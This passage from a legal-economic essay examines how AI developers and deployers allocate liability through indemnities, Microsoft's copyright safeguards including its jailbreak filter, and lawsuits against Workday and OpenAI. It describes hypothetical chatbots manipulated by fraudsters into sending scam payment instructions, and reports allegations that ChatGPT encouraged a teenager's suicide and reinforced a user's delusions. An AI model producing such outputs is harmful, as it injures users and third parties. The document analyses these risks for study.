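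The deployer's best argument rests on the remaining phrase, "violations of law". Its lawyer would say that negligence violates the law because it breaches a legal duty. Anthropic's lawyer would answer that people who draft contracts write "negligence" when they mean it, and that section L.3 of the same document uses the word when limiting liability. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, so on the text alone, carelessness in its safeguards probably does not release the customer from the indemnity.

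California courts may read K.3 more favorably to customers than its wording suggests. In the window supplier's case, the California Supreme Court noted that a company seeking indemnity for its own active negligence needs particularly clear wording, which courts will read strictly against it. K.3 only leaves negligence off a list, which is not a clear promise to cover it. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. But the parties also agree to treat neither as the drafter, and Anthropic would use that to resist a strict reading.

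A new statute could change the answer without anyone editing the contract. If a law required developers to run fraud filters, operating without one would be both a violation of law under K.3 and a breach of D.1. The way the victim's lawyers word the complaint also matters, because K.3 depends on the "underlying allegation". If they accused Anthropic of breaking a consumer protection statute, the deployer would have grounds for refusing to pay for the defence. Those grounds would be much weaker if they alleged only carelessness.

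### A $5m fraud

Suppose a travel company pays $600,000 a year for the model behind its booking chatbot. A fraudster poses as a customer and gets the chatbot to send convincing payment instructions to a tour operator, which wires $5m to the wrong account. The fraudster disappears, and the tour operator sues both the travel company and the developer. The court finds both careless and orders the travel company to pay $3m and the developer $2m. Each defendant's lawyers cost $500,000.

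The developer's copyright indemnity doesn't apply here, since nobody has infringed anything, but the travel company's promise to the developer does. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, that promise covers the claim however careful the travel company was, because the claim relates to a customer application. Under Anthropic's terms, it covers the claim because the claim relates to an end user's inputs (the fraudster's messages) and presumably also to use that violates the usage policy.

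| | Indemnity applies in full | Developer bears the cost of its own carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company's share of the damages | $3m | $3m |
| Travel company's lawyers | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Developer's share, repaid by the travel company | $2m | $0 |
| Developer's lawyers, paid by the travel company | $0.5m | $0 |
| **Total for the travel company** | **$6m** | **$3.5m** |
| **Total for the developer** | **$0** | **$2.5m** |

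OpenAI's clause as written leads to the middle column. Anthropic's leads to the right-hand column if K.3 applies to carelessness, and to the middle column if it doesn't. If California law governs the contract, its rule about active negligence might also put a customer of either company in the right-hand column. One unsettled question of interpretation therefore makes a difference of $2.5m to the travel company, which is more than four years of fees.

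The travel company in the middle column has no cap on what it could owe under its indemnity. Both contracts limit each side's liability to the previous twelve months' fees, here $600,000, and exempt indemnities from the limit. The exemption applies to both sides, but the developer's indemnity covers only copyright claims, while the deployer's covers everything else.

The travel company could try to recover some of its $6m by claiming that OpenAI broke the contract. OpenAI warrants that its services match their documentation. If the documentation described a fraud filter that did not work, the travel company would have a claim, but it could recover at most $600,000. OpenAI might also argue that the payment to the tour operator was an indirect loss, which the agreement generally excludes.

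The cap on OpenAI's liability does not apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent, meaning its carelessness went far beyond an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's section L.3 has no such exception, and it covers negligence claims as well as contract claims, to the maximum extent the law permits. Anthropic also does not warrant that its service matches any documentation.

If the court awarded punitive damages against OpenAI, to punish rather than to compensate, the two companies would also dispute who should pay them. OpenAI's older Business Terms let a party recover punitive damages through an indemnity. The 2025 agreement drops that provision, so the travel company could refuse to repay them unless it had broken the agreement's usage restrictions. Those restrictions forbid it to "permit" end users to break the law, so the companies would have to argue about whether failing to stop a fraudster amounts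 to permitting the fraud.

The travel company would also run the developer's defence. Both contracts give control to the company that pays, so the travel company would choose the developer's lawyers and direct their work, although the developer could reject some settlements. The travel company's own best defence might be that the developer's filter was very poor. Under the middle column it has no reason to prove this, because it would have to reimburse the developer for any share of the damages it shifted to the developer. If the court had ordered OpenAI to pay the whole $5m, the travel company would still owe $6m.

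Now suppose the travel company has only $2m and no insurance, and $1m of that goes to lawyers for both defendants. The travel company owes the tour operator $3m and the developer $2m, so if they share the remaining $1m in proportion, the tour operator gets $600,000 and the developer $400,000. The developer also pays the tour operator $2m directly, so the tour operator recovers $2.6m of its $5m.

Without the indemnity, the travel company would have paid only its own lawyers and would have had $1.5m left for the tour operator, which would have recovered $3.5m in total. The indemnity saves the developer $900,000 and reduces the tour operator's recovery by the same amount. This depends on each defendant owing only its own share. If the court held each liable for the full $5m, the tour operator could collect the shortfall from the developer.

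### Closest to the user

Defenders of the customer indemnity can point out that the travel company knew its business better than the developer did, and could easily have prevented the fraud by forbidding the chatbot to send any payment details. The contracts are consistent with this argument. Under OpenAI's agreement, if an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI asks the customer to suspend the account and acts itself only if the customer is slow. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding when a person should review the model's answers. On this reading, an uncapped indemnity gives the travel company a $6m incentive to prevent such fraud.

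The objection, as in the $10m example, is that a developer that pays nothing either way saves nothing by building a better fraud filter. The contracts also show that developers, as well as deployers, can act against misuse. OpenAI keeps the right to use customers' content to prevent abuse, and both companies can suspend a customer whose users break the rules.

The objection seems right about the contract, but it understates the reasons developers still have to be careful. A $6m bill might bankrupt the travel company and cost the developer a customer worth $600,000 a year. The developer still bears the loss when a deployer is insolvent, and bad publicity still hurts it. OpenAI also has uncapped liability for gross negligence, which is a further reason not to be reckless. The customer indemnity removes the financial penalty for ordinary carelessness when the customer can pay the victims' claims.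 Customers who can pay are often the larger ones, through whom the most users reach the model.

Adding the word "negligence" to the list in K.3 would restore much of that penalty. The travel company would still pay $3.5m for its own failure, and the developer would pay $2.5m for its own. But the two companies would then dispute who was careless, and the travel company would control the developer's defence while hoping for a finding against the developer. A contract that divided losses by fault would therefore have to let each side run its own case.

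### Copyright and everything else

The same pattern holds for physical injury and cyberattacks. If a deployer's chatbot tells a diabetic user to skip insulin, or an end user gets it to write malware that shuts down a hospital, the claims don't involve intellectual property, so the deployer gets no indemnity. If the victims also sue the developer, the deployer will probably have to indemnify the developer.

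OpenAI's output indemnity covers a hospital using ChatGPT for Healthcare if somebody claims copyright in the wording of a clinical note, but not if the note is wrong and a patient dies. Under the service terms, clinicians are to verify the information and use their professional judgment. Similar terms for OpenAI's financial products leave customers responsible for the decisions they make.

Developers have sensible reasons for the difference. The developer chose the training data, so it can judge the risk of copying better than any customer can. Losses from fraud depend heavily on what each deployer builds, and a promise to cover them might attract the deployers least interested in preventing fraud. A dishonest deployer could also stage a fraud with a friend as the victim and claim the loss from the developer.

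OpenAI and Google already withdraw copyright cover from customers who ignore the safety tools. Nothing obvious prevents a developer from covering fraud on the same condition, with a cap to limit its losses if it misjudges a customer. Buyers' worries about copyright led to four rival offers within months, and large deployers might get similar offers on fraud if they pressed as hard.

The public may learn little about how these promises work in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private. Either developer could honour or refuse an indemnity without anyone other than the customer finding out.

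## Microsoft's copyright commitment and the safeguards it requires

Microsoft publishes a list of the precautions its customers must take to keep their copyright cover, with the date each one took effect. This makes its Customer Copyright Commitment the closest real case of the conditional indemnity that gave the best result in the $10m example. Many of the models Microsoft sells are OpenAI's, but Microsoft takes the developer's place in its contracts with deployers.

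### From Copilot to Azure OpenAI

On September 7, 2023, Microsoft announced that it would defend business customers if a third party sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants, and would pay any settlement or judgment. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Hossein Nowbar, its chief legal officer, gave the reasons in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*. They argued that because Microsoft charges for the Copilots, it should be responsible for legal problems that come from using them. Microsoft had already defended customers against patent claims for about two decades. They also thought Microsoft should be the one to address authors' concerns about AI. Microsoft had built filters into the Copilots to make copying less likely, and requiring customers to use them would create "incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns".

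That last reason is an economic argument, and it works only if customers know about the requirement and can meet it. Microsoft also had a commercial reason, which it acknowledges in the post. Some customers were worried about copyright claims, and Microsoft wanted them to buy.

The commitment took effect on October 1, 2023. Despite its name, it also covered patents, trade secrets, some trademark claims and the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and likeness. It excluded defamation and every other claim unrelated to intellectual property (Microsoft, 2023). If a Copilot falsely described a local builder as a convicted thief, a customer that published the description would have to defend itself.

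Microsoft also left out free products, consumer products and custom-built copilots. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* attributes the exclusion of custom-built copilots to their weaker safety mechanisms. But on November 15, 2023, Microsoft extended the commitment to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses build their own products on OpenAI's models, and gave the commitment its present name. The extension was riskier because a deployer on Azure writes its own instructions for the model and can change the filters.

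Under the Microsoft terms of August 2026, a customer must meet five conditions to be covered. It must not have disabled, evaded or interfered with the product's safety systems. It must not use output that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe. It must have the rights to its input, and the claim must not concern a trademark used in trade. These four conditions apply to every covered product and resemble the exclusions at OpenAI and Google. The fifth applies only where the customer can configure the safety systems, and requires the customer to have implemented every safeguard on Microsoft's list.

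A customer that meets all five also stops owing Microsoft a defence over the same output, a point that OpenAI's terms leave less clear.

### The list of safeguards

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a web page separate from the contract, lists the requirements for Azure OpenAI and for GitHub Copilot.

| Safeguard | Who needs it | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright | Every deployer on Azure OpenAI | December 1, 2023 |
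| Tests for copied material, with a report kept on file | Every deployer on Azure OpenAI | December 1, 2023 |
| Protected-code filter and jailbreak filter | Deployers whose products generate code | December 1, 2023 |
| Protected-text filter and jailbreak filter | Deployers whose products do open-ended writing | December 1, 2023 |
| No cover for output that a delayed filter flags afterwards | Deployers of code or writing products that use delayed filtering | May 21, 2024 |
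| Duplicate detection set to block, or compliance with cited licences | GitHub Copilot customers | November 1, 2023 |

Suppose a regional newspaper builds a writing assistant for its reporters on Azure OpenAI. One of the assistant's drafts repeats four paragraphs from a rival's story, the newspaper prints the draft, and the rival sues.

The newspaper first needs to show that it gave the model an instruction against infringement. Microsoft calls this a metaprompt, which is text that the deployer writes and the model receives with each user's request. Microsoft supplies sample wording, so adding the instruction takes a few minutes. The instruction alone is weak protection because models don't always follow instructions.

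The testing requirement takes much more work. The newspaper must have tried to make its own product reproduce other people's writing, either through red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke failures, or through systematic measurement. If the tests found significant and continuing copying, the newspaper must have addressed it. It has to keep the report and give it to Microsoft when it makes a claim. The customer does not have to test Microsoft's own services. Microsoft sets no pass mark, so a customer can't be certain in advance that a minimal report would be enough.

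Deployers must turn on the protected-text filter, which looks for existing published text in the model's answers, and set it to block. Deployers that generate code can either block matching code or let it through with a note of its source, provided they then comply with the licence. Letting matches through makes sense for software because programmers publish a great deal of code that anyone may reuse on conditions such as crediting the author. GitHub's duplicate-detection setting offers the same choice.

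The jailbreak filter, which Microsoft calls Prompt Shield, checks what users type for attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. The filter must block these attempts, not just label them. Some deployers show users answers before the filters have finished checking, because this is faster. Since May 2024, these deployers have not been covered for text that the filter flags late, and have been covered for code only if they follow its licence. Image generation, speech transcription and all other uses have no requirements beyond the instruction and the tests.

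The burden of proof is on the customer, so the newspaper must show that it met every relevant requirement, which takes a record of its settings on the day the assistant wrote the draft. Microsoft can add requirements for existing services with six months' notice, and requirements for a new product or feature can apply from its launch. The newspaper could therefore lose its cover if it doesn't act on a new requirement.

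Nothing on the list applies to products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Microsoft builds in the safety systems and the customer cannot change them. The other four conditions still apply, so a company can lose its cover for an output if an employee produced it by tricking Copilot into ignoring its restrictions.

### Why it resembles the conditional indemnity

Microsoft's commitment treats copying much as the monitoring condition treated fraud in the $10m example. If the newspaper has the protected-text filter on and a rival's paragraphs still get through, Microsoft pays for any resulting copyright claim. The newspaper has to leave the filter on to keep its cover, and Microsoft can save money by improving it. The filter runs on Microsoft's service, so Microsoft can probably check in its own records whether it was on.

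The match is imperfect, partly because the conditions are all-or-nothing. Microsoft will not defend a newspaper that tested carefully but lost the report, even if the copying had nothing to do with the tests. It is also much harder to verify whether a reporter "should know" that a draft copies someone than to verify a setting. If Microsoft read that condition broadly, it could refuse many of the claims its filter should have prevented, and would then have less reason to improve the filter.

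### Changes during 2026

Microsoft edited the commitment several times in 2026, and it became harder to tell from the contract alone what a customer has to do. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the Microsoft licensing advisory firm SAMexpert, reports that Microsoft updated the list of safeguards on March 20. By then the list included a section on Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots, which the commitment had covered since June 2025. The commitment covers the output of an outside model connected to Copilot Studio only if the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the safeguards above.

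On June 1, Microsoft deleted the sentence in its contract terms that named Copilot Studio as a covered product. The June 1 entry in its *Summary of Changes* doesn't mention the deletion. Copilot Studio apparently remained covered because it was still on the list of safeguards, but a lawyer who read only the contract could easily have concluded otherwise.

The fifth condition also changed. Microsoft's June terms named Azure OpenAI together with any other product that has configurable safety systems. In August Microsoft dropped the name and made all such products subject to the same list. SAMexpert points out that the safeguards apply because a customer could change the settings, whether or not it ever does. Microsoft can also revise the list without changing the contract's wording, so a customer may need the version that was in force when the model produced the disputed output to prove it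 is covered.

Between June and August, Microsoft changed its description of customers from "solely responsible" to just "responsible" for the applications and agents they built with its AI. This small edit concerns more than copyright. Microsoft described its summer edits to the section containing this wording as minor updates for clarity, but the August version is more useful to a deployer that wants Microsoft to share the blame for a harmful chatbot.

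### How far the conditions reach beyond copyright

Of the safeguards on the list, only the jailbreak filter does much to prevent misuse other than copyright infringement. Microsoft markets it as a defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in what the model reads) and lists copyright detection as a separate feature. The filter can stop a user from getting the model to write a scam as well as from extracting a novel.

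But the list requires the filter only for code generation and open-ended writing. If the furniture shop's chatbot just answers questions about orders, the list does not require the shop to run the filter that might have protected the retired teacher.

The first condition is broader because it forbids customers from disabling any of the product's safety systems. Microsoft's default settings for its text models filter hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content at medium severity, along with jailbreak attempts and protected text and code. Under a literal reading of the condition, a shop that switched off the violence filter would lose Microsoft's defence against a novelist's copyright claim. But Microsoft lets customers configure all of these filters, which leaves open whether using a setting that Microsoft provides counts as interfering with a safety system.

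Even on the broad reading, the conditions do little about fraud. The default text filters have no category for fraud or malware, and a stranger's polite request for a refund notice contains no violence, hate or jailbreak attempt. The jailbreak filter helps if the shop has told the chatbot to discuss only orders and the stranger tries to argue it out of that rule. It protects the limits set by the deployer and the model's maker, so a deployer that has set none gets much less from it.

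The penalty for switching the filter off also depends on the risk of a copyright claim rather than the risk of misuse. Suppose the shop faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a copyright claim that would cost it $200,000. The cover is worth about $200 a year to the shop, however much fraud its chatbot makes possible. If the filter turns away a few real customers each month, the shop will save money by disabling it.

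Some deployers find the filter annoying. In April 2026 a user on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum advised another to disable Prompt Shields, calling them "notorious for over-triggering on legitimate requests". One forum answer doesn't show how common the problem is. The newspaper would lose its copyright cover if it followed this advice, so it has a reason to find another fix, while the shop has little reason to hesitate.

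### Whether customers can meet the conditions

Critics have doubted from the start that the promise is worth much. Foley (2023), in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, quotes Michael Cherry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, who said the conditions might act as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. Cherry's main worry was the rule that customers must have the right to use their inputs. People often don't know whether they have that right, especially when it depends on an exception such as fair use. An employee who pastes a magazine article into a Copilot and asks for a summary may have broken the rule without thinking about it.

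*Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services* (Berry, 2025), also published by Directions on Microsoft, predicts that most customers will probably never be able to use the protection. Compliance is likely to require extra services, staff training and money. Directions sells its research to companies that buy from Microsoft, so it has some interest in finding the terms difficult, although anyone can read the conditions.

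If Berry is right, the commitment could do more harm than good. Cherry expected customers to assume that they were covered and could use Copilot as much as they wanted. Customers who believe this have less reason to be careful, which is the same moral hazard that insurance creates. If they have also never read the list of required safeguards, they won't take the precautions that were supposed to offset that hazard.

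The defaults are the best answer to the criticism. An Azure deployer that keeps the default settings has the jailbreak filter and both protected-material filters running on text models, so it meets the most technical requirements without doing anything. The defaults may have gaps, because Microsoft's list for chat models that also accept images omits the protected-material filters, and a deployer using one of those models should check. A deployer that relies only on the defaults still doesn't meet all the requirements, because it hasn't written the instruction or run the tests. A bank with a compliance department can do both as part of a normal project. The furniture shop probably won't, and may not learn about the test report until it needs one.

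Berry's prediction is therefore most convincing for small companies that build their own products. It is less convincing for office workers using a standard Copilot, because their employers have no list to comply with. Cherry's point about inputs, however, applies to both groups.

Microsoft has also expanded its commitment over time. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended the indemnity to pre-release features from July 9, 2025, for customers with a volume licence or a GitHub Customer Agreement, and lifted the indemnity's liability cap. OpenAI and Google exclude most of their early features. Microsoft would be unlikely to expand the indemnity if it were losing money on copyright claims, but low losses may mean either that the filters work well or that few customers qualify.

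Microsoft's announcements, contract terms and list of safeguards don't give figures on how many customers have asked for a defence, how many Microsoft has turned down, or how many keep the filters on. Such figures would help show whether the indemnity affects what deployers do. The filters are on by default, so their use alone doesn't show that the indemnity changed anyone's behaviour. Microsoft could test this by comparing how often deployers switch off the jailbreak filter in writing products, where the list requires the filter, and in products where it doesn't.

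### Applying the same structure to fraud and cyberattacks

In their standard terms, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google indemnify deployers only against intellectual property claims. If a deployer uses Microsoft's online services where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical or environmental damage, the deployer must instead defend and indemnify Microsoft, without any cap. This includes claims that Microsoft itself was negligent (Anthropic's list of exceptions does not mention negligence). The deployer must also design its application to keep people reasonably safe when the service fails, but doing so does not release it from the indemnity.

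Microsoft can fairly reply that it did not design the services for such uses and that the clause discourages them. A hospital that reads it may keep a human in charge of drug doses. But a hospital that uses the services anyway and takes every precaution still pays for Microsoft's mistakes.

A fraud commitment modeled on the copyright one would also list precautions. The deployer might have to run the jailbreak filter, forbid its chatbot from sending payment details, test whether strangers can get scam messages out of it, and keep the test report. A commitment covering cyberattacks might require the deployer to verify the identity of end users who ask for help with security work. The developer would defend a deployer that had taken these precautions and pay up to a stated amount.

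That amount need not be large. In the $10m example, the fraud filter would cost a developer with ten identical customers $22,000 per customer. If the developer promised up to $1m per fraud to each customer that monitors, the filter would save it $30,000 per customer (3 per cent of $1m), so it would install the filter. The deployer would bear the other $9m and would keep monitoring.

The main obstacle is probably detection. Software can compare a draft with a published article, but a fraudulent refund notice can be word for word the same as a real one. Often the deployer has to make the useful checks itself, such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details, and the developer can't see whether it does. Losses could also arrive together, because a new jailbreak may work against thousands of deployers in the same week. A $1m limit for each customer would not protect the developer against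 a thousand claims.

Developers also had reasons to cover copyright that don't apply to fraud. Customers were asking for it in 2023, and Microsoft already faced a class action over the code behind GitHub Copilot. Defending a customer lets Microsoft choose the lawyers who argue legal questions that matter to its own case, a benefit it wouldn't get from defending a lawsuit over one chatbot's scam message.

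A developer could still make a small offer. It could start with a few large deployers whose payment checks it is allowed to audit, and set the limit low enough that a week of heavy losses would not ruin the developer.

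## When injured people sue the developer directly: Workday and OpenAI

A contract between a developer and a deployer does not bind outsiders, and in two American cases outsiders sued the developer directly. Job applicants sued Workday over software that employers used to screen them, and the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. Both cases were still open in late 2026.

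### Job applicants against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications, so Workday is in the developer's position and the employers are its deployers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

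The federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employers, and Workday argued it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor becomes an agent when employers hand over work they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling means Workday can be liable but leaves open whether it discriminated.

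Most software vendors don't face this kind of liability. Lin explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

A company that sells access to a general-purpose model is harder to classify. If an employer writes instructions asking the model to rank CVs, the developer can argue that it sold something like a spreadsheet, and a rejected applicant can answer that the model did the ranking. Lin looked at what job the employer had delegated, which helps the applicant. But the developer never agreed to screen anyone and may not know that the employer is using its model that way.

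Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor knew that its tool rejected every applicant from historically Black colleges but the employers using it did not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that without a claim against the vendor, it appeared that nobody would be liable. A customer indemnity has a similar weakness when only the developer knows about a flaw, because it makes the customer pay for a flaw it could not have fixed.

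Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday wanted this result, but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Under that doctrine, a hiring practice that shuts out a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it, so a vendor can face liability for a tool it failed to check.

On May 16, 2025, the court preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants to be notified of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (June 2026). On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to reject nationwide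 classes that, by its own account, could include millions of people. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

In its filings, Workday argues that its customers are responsible. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge, and says that each employer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, the applicants will have difficulty showing that the AI caused the rejections.

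The hearing could matter to Workday as much as the 2024 ruling did. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and few rejected applicants could afford to sue a company that size alone. If the judge breaks up the collective, Workday could still be held liable but will probably face far fewer claims.

### Whether a vendor can pass on a discrimination claim

American courts have restricted indemnities for liability under anti-discrimination law, partly because of moral hazard. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the owner of several apartment complexes had settled claims that they were inaccessible to disabled people, and tried to recover its losses from the architect. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, refused because the owner had its own duty under federal law and would have less reason to comply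 if a contract could shift the whole cost to someone else. The court also rejected the owner's negligence and contract claims because they sought the same money on different legal grounds.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let a city seek payment from a contractor in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017). The city faced a claim over an inaccessible bus terminal and wanted the contractor to pay for the contractor's own failures. The court distinguished the apartment case because the owner there had tried to shift its entire loss.

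In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for paying women less than men had no federal right to make its unions share the cost. The airline was not relying on a promise of indemnity, so the decision doesn't settle what happens when there is one.

None of these cases involved hiring software, but their reasoning carries over fairly well. Suppose a hospital chain promises to indemnify its screening vendor against every claim arising from the chain's use of the tool, and rejected applicants win $4m from the vendor. The vendor would probably bear the full $4m under the Fourth Circuit's approach, but under the Ninth Circuit's it might recover the share the chain caused. If a quarter of the harm came from the chain's choice of a setting that penalised long career breaks, the chain would owe $1m and the vendor would bear the other $3m.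 Under either approach, the vendor has a reason to test its tool for bias.

An indemnity for legal fees might survive if the vendor won, since a vendor that discriminated against nobody has not escaped any duty.

The limits also don't extend beyond discrimination law. When a stranger uses a shop's chatbot to defraud a retired teacher, no comparable federal rule prevents the developer from collecting from the shop under an indemnity. Section 2773 of the California Civil Code voids an indemnity for a future act if the protected company knows, when it acts, that the act is unlawful. That section would not void the indemnity of a developer that was merely careless about its fraud filter.

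### The Raine family against OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicide, and they claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

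OpenAI provided ChatGPT to Adam Raine directly, so no deployer could owe it an indemnity. But OpenAI's defence depends partly on its terms of use, and a developer could raise the same defence against somebody hurt through a deployer's product.

The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, OpenAI took more care to prevent copyright infringement, for which it indemnifies its business customers, than to prevent self-harm. But the indemnity may not be the reason. For example, software may recognise a song lyric more easily than a person in danger.

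In its November 2025 answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that if any cause could be found, it included Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI pointed to its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

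### When misuse is a defence

Edelson's reply reflects a long-standing rule in product law. In California, misuse defeats a strict liability claim only if it was extraordinary. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the maker must prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse and that the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm. Makers are expected to design for foreseeable misuse, as carmakers do when they build cars to protect careless drivers in a crash. The user's own fault can still reduce the damages.

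This makes OpenAI's terms an awkward defence. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm helps to show that the use was unauthorised, but it is also good evidence that the company foresaw it. Safeguards that respond to users in distress are similar evidence. Once the Raines establish that OpenAI foresaw the danger, the dispute moves to whether the company designed ChatGPT well enough to deal with it. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. California also allows a second test, under which the maker must generally prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks.

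The terms are not much stronger as a contract. California courts do not let a maker disclaim strict product liability, and the European Union has a similar rule for defective products. A minor in California can cancel most contracts, and the heirs can do so if the minor dies. An adult user's agreement could be more useful to a developer against an ordinary negligence claim.

OpenAI has other arguments that don't rely on the terms. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not liable, although they recognise exceptions. They are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That early ruling does not bind California courts.

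On February 3, 2026, a Superior Court of California judge joined the Raines' case with eleven others (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Matthew Raine opposed the move and OpenAI supported it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to run them together. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen such suits by July, and that the families' lawyers expected at least 50. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to find out what responsibility the developer bears.

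### Victims who never accepted the terms

One of the eleven other cases is closer to the retired teacher's situation. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Fortune (2025) described the case as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

Adams's estate is suing over what her son, Soelberg, did with ChatGPT. Adams did not agree to the terms he accepted when he signed up, so OpenAI can't use them as a contract against her estate. It can still argue that his conduct caused her death and that nobody could have foreseen it. Soelberg's own estate has a separate suit in federal court, which OpenAI failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If both cases reach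 judgment, they may show how much it matters that Soelberg had accepted the terms and Adams had not.

OpenAI has made the foreseeability argument in a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. American law does not usually require a company to protect strangers from other people's crimes. That rule probably protects a developer from lawsuits by outsiders better than anything in its terms of use. It works less well against a claim that the product was badly designed, which is why so many of these lawsuits are about design.

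### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the system did so autonomously. So neither the furniture shop, as deployer, nor the company that developed its chatbot could defend against the teacher's claim by saying that the chatbot had acted on its own.

AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. The teacher would still have to prove her case, and both companies could dispute whether the message caused her loss or whether they could have foreseen the fraud. They could also ask the court to assign some of the fault to other people, including the stranger who sent the message. OpenAI could still raise its misuse defence, because that defence is based on a person's conduct and doesn't depend on the AI having acted autonomously. For the same reason,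 Workday could still argue that human recruiters made the decisions, even if the California rule applied to Mobley's federal claims.

Connecticut has a narrower version for employment. Since October 1, 2026, its SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Since the companies cannot blame the machine, the obvious parties left to blame are each other and the end user. As in the travel company's case, a customer indemnity leaves the deployer little reason to blame the developer, so the two companies will tend to agree that the end user was at fault. If the end user has disappeared, the victim may be the only person in court with an interest in showing that the developer's filter was poor.

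### Which costs stay with the developer

A customer indemnity passes on the developer's largest costs but leaves it with several others.

| Cost to the developer | Can it pass the cost to a deployer? |
|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | Yes, if the deployer must defend it and can pay |
| Damages or settlement for fraud or injury | Usually, if the deployer can pay |
| Damages for discrimination | At most the part the deployer caused, and perhaps none |
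| Staff time spent on documents and testimony | Mostly not |
| Bad publicity and lost customers | No |
| Claims over the developer's own consumer app | No, because there is no deployer |

Defending a lawsuit can take a lot of a developer's staff time. According to the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's order, the ChatGPT cases would involve terabytes of data and testimony from numerous company witnesses. A deployer might pay the developer's lawyers, but it can't give the developer's engineers their time back or keep embarrassing internal emails out of court.

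Publicity also seems to have some effect. Before any court had found it liable, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, on the day the Raines sued, and later announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. It is impossible to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without the lawsuit. Public attention can also bring further claims. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

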